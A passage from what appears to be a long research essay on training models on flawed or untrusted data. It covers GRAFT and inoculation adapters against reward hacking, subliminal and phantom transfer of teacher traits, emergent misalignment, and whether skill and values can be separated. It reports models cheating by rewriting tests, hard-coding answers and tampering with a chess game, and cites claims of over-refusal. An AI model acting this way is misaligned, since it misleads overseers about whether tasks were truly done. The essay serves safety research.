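GRAFT and inoculation adapters seem most suitable for the software firm, because it can flag some of its flawed transcripts or collect examples of cheating. GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter on the coding transcripts, but this comparison again used only one training run per method.

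### Why unflagged cheating stays out of the main part

GRAFT's main adapter is trained on unflagged hacks, so something must limit what it learns from them. Ward and colleagues suggest absorption and inoculation as explanations that could apply to supervised fine-tuning. In inoculation, the removable adapter already makes an unflagged hack probable, so training changes both adapters less.

The two effects could work together. Suppose the removable adapter makes rewriting a test as likely as the inoculation prompt did in the earlier example, so the push towards it falls from 0.95 to 0.20. If absorption then sends three quarters of that push to the removable adapter, the main adapter gets 0.05. With neither effect and an equal split, the main adapter would get about 0.48.

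The best direct evidence for absorption comes from Shilov and colleagues. After training their English and Spanish model with routing, they turned the masking off and measured how strongly new text would change each part. Spanish text would mostly have changed the part reserved for Spanish. But both languages would have changed the main part by similar amounts, so the size of the updates alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked into it. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in a design where only one module contributed to each prediction. This fits their explanation, since a removable part can't absorb an example it doesn't help predict.

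The evidence is weaker for GRAFT. When Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small reinforcement learning tasks, updates from hacks didn't separate clearly between the adapters. GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter, which suggests that inoculation by fixed weights isn't the whole explanation. A simpler possibility in reinforcement learning is that a model already earning full reward from one kind of cheating has little reward to gain from discovering another.

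Both absorption and inoculation require the removable part to learn something general about cheating, which it sometimes does. Ward and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles and then tested it on programming problems, where it hadn't been rewarded for cheating. With the removable adapter attached, it cheated on 39.6% of the problems, mostly by hard-coding the expected answers, which wasn't possible in the puzzles. Without the adapter, the rate was 9.9%, close to the original model's 11.5%. But with four other versions of the prompts, the adapter hardly affected cheating.

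If the model generalises too narrowly from the flagged cheats, the others stay in the main part of the network. In one small task, models earned extra reward for adding needless words such as "indeed" to their answers to sums. GRAFT worked when the monitor could detect "indeed" but not three similar words. When Ward and colleagues swapped which words it could detect, the trained model cheated about 60% of the time. The firm is probably safer flagging a few examples of every kind of cheating it knows about than many examples of one kind.

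### Skill lost with the deleted part

Deletion can also remove skill. Unflagged honest transcripts change both adapters, so some of the debugging skill they teach may end up in the removable one. On small reinforcement learning tasks, GRAFT cheated less than a penalty for detected cheating but often performed worse. Cloud and colleagues saw a more severe loss when they routed twenty words about virology to one region of a language model and then deleted that region. The deletion damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions about virology, though brief further training repaired most of the damage to ordinary text.

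Training the main part alone from time to time can reduce the problem. When Ward and colleagues left this step out, performance fell almost to zero on two of six small tasks, though leaving it out made no significant difference on the arithmetic puzzles. In reinforcement learning, the model can also come to cheat so consistently that it never attempts an honest solution. The main part then has no honest solutions to learn from, and deleting the removable part doesn't help.

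A more basic problem for the firm is that the flagged transcripts contain skilled debugging, and GRAFT prevents the main adapter from learning anything from them. As the firm catches more of the flawed transcripts, the main adapter has less skilled debugging to learn from. If the firm flagged all 4,750 flawed transcripts, the main adapter would learn from only the 250 clean ones.

Routing smaller pieces could avoid much of this. Cloud and colleagues routed individual words, and the firm could similarly let the debugging lines train both adapters while the lines that rewrite the test train only the removable one. It would have to mark those lines in context, because the same edit can be cheating in one transcript and a legitimate correction in another. Even this wouldn't separate the skill from the cheating when the cheat itself contains the skill, as in an ingenious exploit. An inoculation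 adapter has an advantage here, because the adapter the firm keeps is trained on the full flawed transcripts, including the debugging.

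## Learning from a more capable model that is not trusted

The software firm is training its model on transcripts from a more capable model that often cheats. So far the danger has been cheating that a good enough reviewer could find. Even if the firm had such a reviewer and kept only the transcripts without cheating, its model might still pick up some of the other model's tendency to cheat from them.

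*Distillation* is training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. In *subliminal learning*, the student acquires a trait of the teacher from data that doesn't mention or show the trait.

### Numbers from a model that loves owls

Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The teacher model is given a prompt saying that it loves owls, and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards any answer that refers to owls. The student starts as a copy of the same model without the prompt, and after training on the remaining numbers, it also prefers owls.

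In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with other animals, using 10,000 answers for each dataset. With the model's default system prompt, a student whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned them in up to 50.4% of its answers about animals, compared with 8.9% before training. Cloud, Le and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the trait was general misalignment instead of a favourite animal.

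The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it largely disappeared when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing. It also disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small adapter, so they called it an artefact of adapters. That conclusion seems too strong, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer with all the weights trained.

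### The argument from shared starting weights

Cloud, Le and colleagues explained the effect with a second experiment, on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student began with the same weights and learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it could then read digits too. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) replicates the experiment and reports an average accuracy of 55%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

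Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work through the reason for a single training step. Let $\Delta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ describe how the copied outputs respond to each weight. Close to the shared starting point, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta$. A step of size $\eta$ towards matching them changes the student's weights by

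$$\delta=\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

The student's step therefore never goes against the teacher's change, and it goes partly in the same direction whenever that change affects the outputs the student copies.

Suppose learning to love owls raised one of the teacher's weights by 0.3 and another by 0.4, in proportion to how much each affects the preference. Only the first weight also affects the numbers. A student that matches the numbers raises its own first weight by 0.3 and gains $0.3^2/(0.3^2+0.4^2)$, or 36%, of the teacher's extra preference. In a model with different starting weights, the weight that affects the numbers may have no effect on the preference for owls.

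*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only the student's first step of training. In the digit replication, copying the extra outputs and learning to read digits pulled the weights in compatible directions on 78% of steps. The average agreement was tiny (a cosine of 0.0075, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it lasted long enough for its effect to add up.

Students pick up a teacher's preference much more readily when the two models share starting weights, but shared weights aren't necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many 160-million-parameter students and compared them with control students whose teachers had no preference. When the teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among them. When the two models had different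 starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

### Why removing the visible signs doesn't stop it

Blank and colleagues attribute the failure of filtering to steering. The prompt about owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction. This makes the teacher talk about owls and also slightly changes which numbers it picks, for reasons specific to that model. A filter can remove the talk of owls, but the student can still learn the direction from the numbers, and it then talks about owls too.

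They tested this by removing the direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote numbers with the prompt still in place. Students trained on those numbers gained almost none of the preference. Undoing a student's shift along the direction it had learned removed more than half of its preference. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, steering had no effect on the model's stated preferences, and subliminal learning also failed.

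Researchers haven't settled which feature of the numbers matters. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random draws that preserved only how often the teacher used each number, and 40 to 92% of the transfer remained in one family of small models, but only 5 to 36% in a second. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal.

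### Phantom transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) shows that subliminal learning doesn't depend on shared weights when the teacher writes ordinary text, so the firm can't protect itself just by choosing a teacher from a different company. The researchers prompted Google's Gemma-3 to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, while it answered everyday requests. They then removed every answer in which a keyword list or a language model detected the bias.

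After training on the remaining answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom about half the time when asked about its favourites. The researchers then gave a language model a full description of the trait and the method and told it to remove suspicious answers. It found few, and the rate after this filtering was 56%. When another model paraphrased every answer, the rate was still 44%.

Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn the same associations between wording and subject during pretraining. One of the few answers their filter caught consoled a grieving friend with "Oh, love, how dreadful". Any model trained on enough English would associate that phrase with Britain, whatever its starting weights. So the trait may be transmitted through style here, whereas the number lists mostly relied on quirks of one model. This fits their finding that open-ended requests transmitted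 the trait much better than requests with few reasonable answers. Training on 5,000 examples of the most open-ended requests produced the trait in over 50% of answers, compared with under 20% for the same number of moderately open-ended ones.

### Data amount, task and training method

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually use tens of thousands of separate examples. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that more data makes the trait stronger and more exact. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal grew more than its preference for any rival animal in only 2 of 16 cases, and a teacher that loved tigers might produce a student that preferred lions. With 40,000 examples, the teacher's favorite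 gained the most in 14 of the 16 cases.

Students of a teacher prompted to be evil also gave more unsafe answers as the training data grew. They gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after 10,000 unrelated examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. A firm that tested a small sample of its transcripts could therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale. It could also miss one by testing for too few traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald, and that some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of cases.

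In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of the task and the training method. They trained teachers to give harmful medical or sports responses, then used them to train students on harmless material. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student learns to predict the teacher's words. In *off-policy distillation*, it also learns the probability the teacher gave to every alternative word. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text itself and the teacher only scores each word. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.1-8B students. That share was 6.7% before training, and the teachers averaged 83.3%.

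| Training method | Varied everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Training on mathematics passed on much less misalignment, even though the students saw about six times as many mathematics examples. On-policy distillation did not prevent misalignment from passing to the student, although the student trained on none of the teacher's text. Misalignment rose to 21.8% even when the student learned the teacher's probabilities for textbook answers to the mathematics problems.

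Askin and colleagues also varied the teacher and the text separately. Students of a teacher corrupted on medical tutoring gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when the teacher supplied its own text, and 51.7% when the text came from a model corrupted on sports summaries. With the sports model as teacher, the rates were 16.4% on its own text and 12.8% on the medical model's. The teacher largely determined where the student misbehaved, and the choice of prompts affected how much of the misbehaviour the student picked up.

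### Learning mathematics without the owl

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) looked for ways to pass a teacher model's skill to a student without also passing on an unwanted trait. The student was Llama-3.3-70B, which they treated as trusted, and the teacher was Qwen3-30B, which is better at mathematics. They prompted the teacher to love owls, wolves or elephants, as a harmless stand-in for bad values.

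The training data was 40% solutions to olympiad problems and 60% answers to everyday requests, because training on the mathematics alone transferred too little of the preference to study. The researchers removed answers that contained the animal's name or any of 20 related words, and answers that a language model flagged. Every student then trained on 16,000 examples, counting repeats.

| Training data | Names the teacher's animal | Mathematics accuracy |
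|---|---|---|
| 16,000 examples, once each | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 examples, 16 times each | 2% | About the same |
| Prompts paraphrased | 22% | 78% |
| Answers paraphrased in chunks | 11% | 73% |
| Whole answers paraphrased | 5% | 53% |

The student did the paraphrasing itself. When it rewrote a long solution all at once, it tended to shorten the solution and drop reasoning that made it worth learning from. Rewriting a few paragraphs at a time avoided much of this loss. Paraphrasing only the prompts left the teacher's solutions intact, so it did not reduce the skill the student learned, but it also left most of the preference in place.

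Repetition worked far better. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that a student that sees the same examples many times memorises their wording instead of learning the faint patterns they share, but they consider the mechanism unclear. A simple calculation shows why the number of separate examples could matter. Suppose each example pulls the student towards owls with a strength of 0.02, against random variation of 1. Averaging over $n$ separate examples gives a signal-to-noise ratio of $0.02\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.6 for 1,000 examples and 2.5 for 16,000. Repeating an example repeats its noise, so it doesn't raise the ratio. A proof method that appears openly in each solution might have a strength of 1, which gives a ratio of 32 with 1,000 examples.

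Dong and colleagues' results support this. When they kept the training set at 60,000 rows but included more distinct examples, the trait grew stronger. But reusing a small set of examples may not limit the transfer when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, a few hundred texts, each reused several times, transferred about 90% as much preference as 20,000 did. This might be because probabilities contain less random variation than single sampled words.

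Prasanna and colleagues tried mixing in trusted data by replacing 5, 10 or 20% of the teacher's examples with the student's own answers. This reduced the preference but also the gain in mathematics, and the trade-off was no better than with the teacher's data alone.

Inoculation prompting, which means prompting the student to show the trait during training, preserved its mathematical skill but worked well only when the prompt named the trait precisely. Telling the student that it loved animals in general was much less effective than telling it that it loved owls. A firm that doesn't know what is wrong with its teacher can't write such a precise prompt. The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) might help, because it approximately recovers the prompt behind a teacher's trait from the teacher's data, but it was tested on datasets built to contain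 such a trait.

### How far the asymmetry holds

These defences rely on the teacher's skill being visible in each solution, while its trait, after filtering, can be passed on only through faint statistical traces. Anything that disrupts those traces but leaves the solutions readable should therefore preserve the skill and remove the trait.

Part of the evidence for this comes from a love of owls, a simple trait that is easy to measure, but Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge that the student may only have learned to bring up the word "owl". Worse traits can also pass through traces. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat in a chess game that a model can win only by tampering with it. Students trained on its number lists, including its probabilities for each number, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for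 the original model. Nobody has yet tested whether repetition would block that tendency. Askin and colleagues' student models picked up real misalignment even from mathematics.

A student can also learn a skill from data that doesn't show it. *Beyond Owls* describes a teacher trained to count letters. Students that learned from its answers to unrelated requests improved at counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, though a student from a different model family didn't improve. A defence that blocks traces could therefore reduce how much skill the student learns, but probably not by much when the data also shows the skill directly.

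The larger problem for the software firm is that its transcripts can show values as openly as skill. A repair transcript shows whether the model tells the user about a test it couldn't fix and how it treats files it had no reason to touch, while a solution to an olympiad problem contains few choices about conduct. As with stratified inoculation, repetition would also strengthen any cheat the reviewer missed. GRAFT can deal with some visible cheating of this kind, but only if part of that cheating is flagged.

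The firm's 250 clean transcripts would suit repeated training, because there are few enough for a reviewer to check each one closely. Prasanna and colleagues got their best result with only about 400 mathematics solutions. However, Llama presumably knew much of the relevant mathematics already, and a model that has never fixed a bug spanning a dozen files may need many more separate examples. A teacher that deliberately shaped its outputs to pass on its values could also weaken any of these defences.

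## Whether skill and values can be separated

Every method so far treats the commuters' skill and their speeding as separable, so that a learner can learn the skill without the speeding. Whether they are separable depends on which of three questions one asks.

- Can the same skill serve different ends? A getaway driver and an ambulance driver may handle a car equally well.
- Can a learner tell skill and values apart from examples? If the logs don't record who was in the back, the two drives may look the same.
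- Does a trained network store them apart? If it does, an engineer can change what the network does with its ability without damaging the ability.

Skill and values can be separable in one sense but not in another. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that examples of behaviour alone aren't enough to distinguish a demonstrator's skill from their values. Their proof doesn't settle whether a commuter could drive just as well within the speed limit, or whether an engineer could find and remove whatever makes a trained network speed.

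### The case that a skill can serve any end

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates gets his companions to agree that the person best at guarding against a disease is also best at causing it unnoticed. David Hume gave the general argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that people use reason to learn what is true and what causes what, but that reason alone never moves them to act, and their ends come from their desires. On this view, a commuter's knowledge of traffic gaps and braking distances has no bearing on whether to obey the speed limit, and a commuter who came to care about the law could still use all of that knowledge.

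The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A planner that can find a route to one destination can usually find a route to another, so the destination is an input that someone could change. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, the commuters' planner accepts any reward, so the policy the company wants, $p_S(R_T)$, exists.

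The orthogonality thesis doesn't require Hume to be right about motivation. Bostrom points out that even if some moral beliefs can move people to act, a very intelligent system might never form those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. But the thesis only concerns what is possible, so it doesn't imply that training will produce a given combination of skill and goal, or that anyone can change the goal afterwards.

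In some experiments, agents have kept their skill in a new situation but pursued the wrong goal, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging competently. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

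To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues ask which kind of policy best explains a run $\tau$. They compare

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\qquad\text{with}\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $R$ ranges over goals, $d$ ranges over policies that needn't have any goal, and $\eta$ is how plausible each one was beforehand. An agent has the wrong goal if it earns little reward and the first number is larger. In a small grid, a policy that kept returning to the goal's old position counted as goal-directed with a probability of over 99.9%. A policy that got stuck when it started somewhere new scored 7%.

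These results favour separation, since the agents learned to run and jump without learning the intended aim. However, in training, reaching the coin took exactly the same skill as reaching the end of the level. The experiment doesn't show that someone could give a trained agent a new goal and keep its skill, which is closer to what the company wants.

It also shows how examples can fail to separate the two even when the reward is correct. Adding variety to the training by placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' choice of goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The maze agents needed much more variety. For the company, a few trips on which the fastest way and the fastest lawful way differ could be more useful than thousands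 on which they are the same.

### Skills that contain norms

Skill and values are harder to separate in nursing, teaching and negotiation. A hospital might want to learn from the nurse with the quietest ward, then find that the nurse sedates patients who don't need it. Taking away the sedation wouldn't leave an excellent nurse, because much of what is missing, such as noticing who is frightened or who doesn't want a treatment, is both competence and concern. Similarly, a teacher who raises marks by leaking the exam hasn't taught. Norms help define success in jobs like these, so nobody can measure the skill while ignoring them.

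Negotiating skill can only partly be separated from values. Reading the other side's face is as useful to a swindler as to an honest negotiator. But a reputation for keeping promises also wins agreements, and a swindler can't maintain that reputation for long.

Norms can also affect which skills a person develops. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre describes a child who plays chess only because an adult gives it sweets for each win. The child has every reason to cheat if it can get away with it. A child who comes to enjoy what only chess offers has a reason to play fairly, because cheating would defeat the purpose. This child will presumably also become better at chess. A coding model rewarded whenever the tests pass is in much the same position as the first child.

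In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes *craft* from *practical wisdom*. A craft, such as building, aims at a product beyond the activity itself. Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about how to live, and acting well is its own end. Aristotle notes that someone who errs on purpose is better at a craft than someone who errs by accident, but worse in practical wisdom. A pianist who plays a wrong note as a joke is still a good pianist, whereas a person who humiliates a friend on purpose is less kind than one who does so by accident. By this test, pulling into a gap in traffic is a craft, while deciding whether to let another driver in takes practical wisdom.

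Aristotle thought that practical wisdom requires both cleverness and the good character to choose one's aims. He defined cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever one aims at, and thought that villains could have it.

Julia Annas puts virtue closer to skill, and in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) she compares becoming virtuous to learning the piano. A pupil begins by copying a teacher, but has to work out which parts of the teacher's playing to follow and why, and then continue without the teacher. A pupil who picks up only the teacher's mannerisms has learned very little. If Annas is right, the ten lawful drivers may be a poor source even of values, because a driver who freezes at an awkward junction may care a lot about other people and still lack part of what it takes to treat them well there.

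Several philosophers deny that virtue is a skill. Philippa Foot, in *Virtues and Vices* (1978), used Aristotle's test to argue that virtue involves the will and is not a mere capacity. Linda Zagzebski made a related case in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996). A retired surgeon who chooses never to operate again can still be a skilled surgeon, but someone who always chooses not to give isn't generous. Defenders of the skill view can accept much of this. Matt Stichter, in *The Skillfulness of Virtue* (2018), treats virtue as a skill joined to a commitment to moral ends. This supports separating skill from values, because a learner could then take the skill from one source and the commitment from another.

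John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) gives a reason to doubt that skill and values can be cleanly separated. On his account, a kind person is sensitive to what a situation requires in a way that no set of rules captures, and someone who didn't care wouldn't see the situation the same way. One objection is that con artists are often very good at noticing distress. That seems right, but they get little practice at weighing one person's distress against another's needs, which is a large part of nursing. A hospital could probably learn from almost anyone how to detect pain, but it would need good nurses to learn what to do about it.

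### What networks store apart

If a network stored ability and conduct in exactly the same place, making its conduct worse should also make it less able. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and tested the models' science knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions before and after. They measured the change in each bad behaviour as a share of the room left for it to grow,

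$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}},$$

where $r$ is how often the behaviour occurs. For Llama-3.3-70B the average was 0.31, a large change, yet its test scores fell by only 1.7 percentage points. Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points, although one of these barely changed in conduct either. The exception that matters most is Ministral-3-14B, which had by far the largest change in conduct, at 0.57, and also lost 6.7 points of capability.

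*Persona features* are one explanation of how a model's conduct can change separately from its skill. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, took the 1,000 features (of 2.1 million) whose activity had risen most, and tried steering the model with each. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other strong features represented sarcasm.

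The researchers' explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters. Some of these characters are more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens them, along with the rest of their behavior. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of answers, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

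A developer can turn much of a model's bad conduct up or down at once. That makes it easier to separate skill from values, but it also makes training on flawed examples riskier. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) that such training tends to make a model bad in general rather than on one subject. They could train a model to give bad advice on one subject only, but they had to penalise changes on other subjects. Becoming bad in general fitted the training data with a smaller change to the model and was more stable. It is plausibly easier for training to strengthen a villainous character the model already knows than to teach it an exception for a single subject, such as medicine.

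The OpenAI results also suggest that a model's general character and its specific habits are partly separate. Retraining a model that had learned to write insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its broad misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

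*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that a single setting controls a model's conduct. The researchers measured how far 822 prompts were from the flawed training data in the original model's internal activity. The fine-tuned model tended to behave worse on closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad conduct. Models that were only told to be evil showed no such pattern on average. Converting the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, roughly halved the misalignment even though the content stayed the same.

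Li and colleagues also compared the internal directions that represented misalignment in models trained on different data. For one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the medically trained model cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. Removing the direction for one kind of bad conduct could therefore make another kind worse.

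How easily good conduct can be restored is also uncertain. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect depended on response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Deleting weights gives a more direct test of whether a network stores two things apart. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, gave each weight $W$ a score,

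$$I(W)=W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W},$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on a harmful response. A negative score means that deleting the weight should make the response less likely. They deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed at most about 0.001% of the weights, or some 140,000 in a model with 14 billion. Harmful answers fell sharply even under attacks designed to get round the model's refusals, and most abilities survived, although the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. Weights found using malware requests also reduced hate speech.

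The models could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it, so knowing about harm and producing it depended on partly different weights. This resembles Aristotle's distinction between cleverness and character more than McDowell's account, in which seeing what a situation requires and caring about it go together.

However, Orgad and colleagues couldn't remove factual knowledge as cleanly by the same method. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the underlying ability remained. The separation was also much clearer in safety-trained models than in their pretrained versions, and in one family it grew gradually across training stages. This suggests that training partly creates the separation. If so, whether a network stores skill and values separately depends partly on how it was trained, and a developer may be able to change it.

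In some networks, values affect even unrelated skills. In *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026), models rated sentences for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10. Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.8 to a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.3 to one about funding clean water. Many models also judged an object to be worth less if it appeared beside a wrongdoing. The researchers then reversed the internal direction for moral value while the model made other judgements. Its grammar ratings improved, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. The skills could therefore still be separated from the values, but the model's moral judgements got worse.

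Separate storage also doesn't guarantee separate behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes steering a model along five directions, for autonomy, tool use, persistence, attitude to risk, and deference. The directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of at most 0.086, but their effects on behaviour overlapped heavily, as if they all controlled how independently the model acted. A firm that increased deference in its coding model might also reduce persistence, which hard debugging requires. The firm would have to test both, because the angles between the directions wouldn't reveal this.

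### When the advantage is the violation

Even a perfect method for separating skill from values couldn't preserve all the commuters' speed, because some of it comes from breaking the limit. Let $V_S$ be the skilled source's performance, $V_T$ the trusted set's, and $V_C$ the performance that the skilled source would achieve if it complied with the rules. Its lead splits into two parts:

$$V_S-V_T=\underbrace{(V_C-V_T)}_{\text{survives compliance}}+\underbrace{(V_S-V_C)}_{\text{depends on the violation}}.$$

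Suppose both groups drive the same ten-kilometre route across town, once in each way.

| | Keeping to the limit | Speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful drivers | 20 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Commuters | 17 minutes | 14 minutes |

The commuters are usually six minutes faster. Three of those minutes come from speeding, and they keep the other three when they obey the limit. A car that takes 17 minutes has therefore learned everything it should, although it looks as if it has lost half the commuters' advantage.

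The company would get a different answer if it measured the value of speeding with the lawful drivers. They save only two minutes by speeding, which would suggest that four of the six minutes would remain without it. The answers differ because a better driver can gain more time from speeding. The commuters' figures are the right ones here, because the company wants to use their skill within the speed limit.

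The best way to measure $V_C$ is to make the skilled source comply, by putting an examiner on board or fitting a speed limiter. The commuters would need some practice first, because a driver who keeps checking an unfamiliar speedometer will be slower than necessary. The company could also compare the two groups in traffic so dense that nobody can exceed the limit. This comparison needs no new driving, but it covers only dense traffic, and the commuters could still gain time by cutting in.

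The rule itself affects the split. If the company tolerated driving slightly over the limit to match other traffic, the compliant time might be 15 minutes, and five of the six minutes would remain. If it set the limiter five km/h below the legal limit as a precaution, it would count some lawful speed as part of the violation. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suspect that something similar happens in language models. They distinguish alignment, which depends on context, from capability control, which forbids some behaviour in every context. They conjecture that most of the performance loss blamed on alignment comes from capability control, and cite models that refuse harmless requests. Their conjecture is a good reason to check how much honest work a safeguard blocks before deciding that the lost performance depended on cheating.

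If the software firm only subtracts the repairs that involved cheating, it may underestimate the capable model's skill, because the model may have cheated on problems it could have solved honestly. Suppose that on 100 hard problems the model passes 80, 50 of them honestly and 30 by cheating, while honest authors pass 30. Subtracting the cheats cuts the model's lead from 50 problems to 20. But if the firm runs the model again with the tests locked and the official answers out of reach, the model might solve 62. Its lead would then be 32, so only 18 of the original 50 depended on cheating.

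A model that has always looked up the answers may do worse than the honest authors when it can't look them up. The firm would then have nothing to learn from it on those problems except how to cheat, and it would be useful to find that out before collecting thousands of transcripts.

The speed advantage that a learner keeps when trained to comply is a minimum for how much of the advantage can survive compliance. On Seo and colleagues' wheeled robot, a clone trained only on examples from the fast runs that had passed a safety filter took 15.8 seconds, about as fast as the skilled operator, but still spent 6.4% of its time too close to obstacles. It beat the clone of the careful runs by 20.2 seconds. DexDICE, which was trained to comply, kept 19.1 seconds of that lead with no violations, so almost none of the advantage in that arena came from taking risks. The remaining 1.1 seconds is too small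 to distinguish from chance variation between trials.

The same calculation is less informative for their simulated driving tasks. DexDICE kept only about 40% of the lead that the policy cloned from the high-performing runs had over the method that stayed close to the safe runs, and even that figure includes the two tasks, out of nine, on which DexDICE broke the safety limit. The other 60% may have depended on violations, or it may reflect skill that didn't require violations but that DexDICE failed to learn. Only a trial in which the skilled source stayed within the safety limit could distinguish between these explanations.

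### Kinds of task, from most to least separable

Most jobs contain several kinds of task, so the ranking applies better to parts of a job than to whole occupations. Skill at finding a vein is much easier to separate from a nurse's values than skill at deciding whether to wake a patient. The ranking is a judgement based on how much of the more skilled demonstrators' advantage would probably remain if they followed the norms, how easy that advantage is to measure, and how far norms define success.

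1. Problems with answers that a sound checker can verify, such as mathematics. If the learner can't tamper with the checker, breaking rules earns nothing, so nearly all the lead survives.
2. Physical tasks with a limit set from outside, such as driving under a speed limit or steering a robot past obstacles. An engineer can measure speed and violations separately, and can enforce the limit to see what is left. The main difficulty is that a manoeuvre practised only at illegal speeds may not work at lawful ones, or may fail the overlap condition because no careful driver has tried it.
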